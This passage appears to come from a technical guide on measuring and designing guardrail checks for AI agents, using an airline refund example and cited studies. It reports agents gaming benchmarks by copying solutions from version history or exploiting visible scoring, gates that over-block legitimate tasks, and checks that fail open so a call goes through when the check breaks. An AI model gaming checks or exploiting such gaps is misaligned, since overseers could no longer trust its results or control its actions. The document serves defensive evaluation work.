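**Rare errors.** Suppose 5% of an agent's citations are wrong, and a check catches 37% of those and blocks 1% of the good ones. For 10,000 citations:

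| | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 wrong citations | 185 | 315 |
| 9,500 good citations | 95 | 9,405 |

Only 185 of the 280 rejections are right, a precision of about 66%. If the check blocked 6% of good citations, precision would be about 25%.

Estimating recall takes many labels when errors are rare. About 3% of the passed citations are wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain six or seven wrong ones on average, but could easily contain as few as two or as many as twelve. The recall estimate could then be anywhere from 24% to 66%. With 2,000 labels, the range narrows to roughly 32% to 44%. Planting known errors takes less labelling, but it measures recall only on the kinds of errors someone thought to plant.

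**Many checks.** If 20 independent checks each wrongly stop 1% of clean runs, together they stop

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of clean runs. The figure would be 1% if they all stopped the same runs, and 20% if they never overlapped. A team that tests each new check separately will see only a small cost each time, so it also needs to measure the whole set together.

Adding checks helps less when they miss the same errors. Suppose four checks each catch 60% of errors. Only 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6% of errors get past all four if their misses are independent, but 40% do if they all miss the same errors. Shared misses are likely when checks read the same data. For example, if an insurance record is attached to the wrong booking, every check that relies on that record will miss the error. To measure the overlap, a team can run every check on the same labelled errors and count those that none of them caught.

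### Choosing what a rejection does

Ray derives a rule for when to block, which in simplified form is

p × cost of the error > (1 − p) × cost of a false block + later cost of blocking

Here p is the probability that the rejected call is wrong, and precision is a reasonable estimate of it. If a wrong refund costs the airline €420 and a false block costs €20 in staff time, then, ignoring the last term, blocking is worthwhile whenever precision is above about 5%. Blocking a document search needs much higher precision, because a bad search result does little damage if later checks can catch it. The team should decide separately for each rule, since gates written from the same policy can differ greatly in precision.

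The last term covers everything that happens because of the block, such as the agent retrying or abandoning a task, and can be measured only in live runs.

### Why replaying old traces is not enough

Replaying recorded runs through a check needs no model calls, gives the same result every time, and is a good way to find bugs. Kekatos and colleagues replayed runs from AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of attacks built from tool calls that look harmless individually. Their five general rules required approval before risky actions such as deletions, payments and sending data out.

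| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

If one run in 100 were a successful attack and the rest were harmless, only about 2% of the alarms would come from successful attacks. Kekatos and colleagues reasonably conclude that the rules are suited to sorting runs for human review, not to blocking them.

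Much of the imprecision comes from missing log data. An AgentDojo user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so none of the 6,899 runs contained an approval, and the rule "no payment without approval" fired on every payment. In τ-bench, where the customer can reply, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained an approval before the agent changed any data. Neither collection recorded the time of each call.

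A narrower rule allowed payments to anyone already in the account's history. It cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but detection also fell, from 79% to 70%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but the rule also reduced false alarms in a set of 700 runs from many models.

Kekatos and colleagues recommend logging twelve fields for each event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and how far to trust the source. Before trusting a replay of a rule, a team should confirm that its log contains the fields the rule reads.

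Even a complete log of an agent's ungated runs can't show what the agent would have done after a block. Ray proves that no analysis of those runs can determine this, because two agents that behave identically without a gate can respond differently to a block. One may stop while the other attempts a new violation.

Ray also ran a small agent live on 949 AgentDojo attack scenarios, with no gate and with two different gates. Both gates were LLM judges, so the results don't apply to fixed rules.

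| | No gate | Lighter gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| User's task completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks, but in the office tasks, where no attack ever succeeded, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

In a second experiment on 389 of these scenarios, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a block can push the agent into a different attack. This is plausible, but the number of successful attacks without a gate also changed between the two experiments, from 45 to 38 on the same scenarios. Some of the attacks that appeared only with a gate may therefore have succeeded by chance, and repeating the run without a gate would show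 how many to expect by chance.

*LEANGUARD* reports live results for a gate that blocks calls using fixed rules. Five Qwen models attempted 278 customer-service tasks under each condition. Average success was 72.7% without the gate, 68.9% when the gate refused calls without explanation, and 70.9% when it gave reasons. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant. One model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions when the gate gave no reasons, and 144 blocked calls for 104 different actions when it did.

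The largest model's success rate appeared to fall from 75.9% to 71.2% when the gate's refusals included reasons. But of the 43 tasks that the model solved only without reasons, 35 had no refusals in the failed run, so the reasons can't explain those failures. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so differences of this size are hard to interpret.

Live runs also show what happens after a false block. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) followed agents after a guard had blocked one of their calls. The agent went on to do what the user had authorised in 12 of the 13 cases where the block was right, but in none of the nine where it was wrong. A replay would count those nine only as wrong verdicts and would not show that the user's task was left undone.

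Reddy and colleagues looked for temptations to break a rule, but the test tasks also have to include legitimate requests. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs every manipulative request with a similar legitimate one. Its combined score gives credit for refusing the manipulative request only in proportion to success on the legitimate one, so an agent that refuses everything scores zero. Neither of the two defences tested in the paper improved this score consistently.

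### When the check itself fails

If a check crashes or times out, the surrounding code determines whether the step goes ahead. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a model and use its reply. Many were fail-open (they let the step go ahead after a failure), apparently by accident.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check that uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with a security policy. Five of the function's six possible outcomes allow the call, including when the reply is empty or unreadable and when the request fails. Two later guards would stop the call if the check crashed, but the function returns an ordinary approval instead of crashing. STORM, which writes research articles, uses a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and rejects it only if the reply starts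 with "No", so a lower-case "no" counts as approval. In Skyvern, which operates web browsers, the policy check refused a click, but the code that performs clicks never read the result.

Code checked the data both before and after the model call in 82% of the places, but only 5.3% met every requirement that Weng and colleagues derived for them. That standard is strict, and most of the gaps were harmless, since adding the missing check would have blocked or limited an exploit for only 114 of 1,697 gaps.

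Failing closed makes sense when an error does much more harm than a delay. A filter for coding agents, also called *PolicyGuard* but distinct from the customer-service system, blocks a prompt if its classifier doesn't return a result within ten seconds. The reasoning is that a leak of confidential data is permanent, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

Stopping everything can also be dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a gate for robots, fails closed for ordinary actions but approves a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping movement and asking a person for help. A third option is to continue with the last validated plan, as *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), a design for controlling mobile networks, does when its model times out. This suits continuous control but not refunds, because each customer's refund needs its own approval.

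For the airline, reasonable defaults could be:

| Step | If the check can't run or decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the fare policy | Go ahead and log the failure | Later checks can still catch a bad passage |
| Save a note | Quarantine the note | The agent can continue without it |
| Cancel and refund | Stop and send the case to a person | The airline may not get the money or the seat back |
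| Hand the customer to a person | Go ahead | The customer needs a way to get help |

Fail-closed designs work badly if the gate lacks permissions that ordinary tasks need. *LEANGUARD* was also tested on simulated applications, where it had permission to read data but not to change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely changed data, their success rate barely fell.

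The team should test these defaults by breaking the check on purpose. It can disconnect the insurance database, return an empty reply and force a timeout, then confirm that the refund stops each time.

### The queue of unresolved cases

Cases the checks can't decide need a person with the time and information to decide them. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that let the agent retry a limited number of times, then block the call permanently and send a person the full history with all the feedback.

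Suppose the airline receives 1,000 cancellation requests a day, 5% are unresolved, and each unresolved request takes six minutes to review. The reviews take five hours a day, which one person can manage. If 10% are unresolved, a reviewer who works eight hours a day falls 20 cases further behind every day.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human code reviewers with agents, predicts that overloaded reviewers will approve whatever looks right. The paper doesn't measure this, but the airline could measure how often its own reviewers do it by adding cases with known answers to their queue. The pipeline should also never approve a case just because it has waited a long time without being reviewed.

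The best way to shorten the queue is to record why each case was unresolved. If many clauses lack a fare class, adding that field once will settle more cases than hiring another reviewer. If the same question of interpretation keeps coming up, the airline can clarify its policy.

### Rules that go out of date

The cancellation gate hard-codes the 24-hour window in which any passenger can cancel. If the airline extends this window to 48 hours, the gate will block valid cancellations until someone changes the code. Each rule should therefore store the number and version of the policy clause it came from, so that software can flag the rule when the clause changes.

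A change in the format of tool calls can also break a check. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran, 2026) rewrote structured tool calls as equivalent shell commands and tested 11 guards on both. On AgentDojo, the share of harmless actions blocked rose by 21 to 47 percentage points for four of the five guards built for agents. General-purpose frontier models were much more stable. Converting the commands back into structured calls before the guard read them removed the problem. A fixed rule that reads the "amount" field needs the same conversion, because a shell command has no such field.

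Precision can shift even if nobody changes the rule or the tools. In the first illustration above, suppose a better model halves the share of wrong citations to 2.5%. With the same recall and false-block rate, precision falls from 66% to 49%. A team should therefore measure its checks again after changing the model, the policy or a tool, and label a small sample regularly in between. A sudden change in the rejection rate is an early warning.

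Exceptions to a rule also need maintenance. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), which handles warnings from code-analysis software, can fix a problem or suppress a warning it classifies as false. It prefers to suppress warnings on a single line, because suppressing them for a whole class could hide problems in code added later. A gate's exceptions should be equally narrow and have an end date.

### Passing the check without doing the task

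An agent can pass a check without achieving what the check was meant to ensure. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to examine 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks for deliberate shortcuts, such as copying the official solution from a code project's version history.

On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, shortcuts were found in 24% of the passed tasks compared for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for Claude Fable 5. For OpenAI's models, the share rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The shares then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Access to version history and the internet varied between tests, so changes in the models may not be the only reason for the fall.

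Agents may take more shortcuts when they can see how the scoring works. Luo and colleagues cite 2025 results from METR in which OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another. METR suggested that how visible the scoring code was might partly explain the difference. In a run that Luo and colleagues examined, the agent knew the first six characters of the correct answer. It invented an input that produced a matching code instead of doing the intended calculation.

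Rejection messages can cause the same problem. If the airline's gate returns "Reason must be illness or weather", the agent may simply enter "illness". A better message is "No reason from the customer on file. Ask for it."

Fixed rules find only some gaming. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), two rule-based conditions accounted for at most 22% of any model's confirmed gaming cases. The rest were fabrications that only a judge could identify. This is another reason to keep labelling a sample of the runs that pass.

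Developers can also end up optimising for the check. If a team adjusts a rule until it works on a set of labelled cases, its precision on those cases will look too good. The team should set aside some labelled cases for the final measurement only. It should also report false blocks and missed errors together, so that a drop in one doesn't hide a rise in the other.

Repairs also need to be tested in live runs. Luo and colleagues describe a benchmark task in which an agent had read protected content through the version history. A patch closed that route, and replaying the agent's commands no longer retrieved anything. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere, and the agent found it in one of seven new live runs. After the team deleted the copy, none of the further attempts reached the protected content, and one solved the task legitimately.
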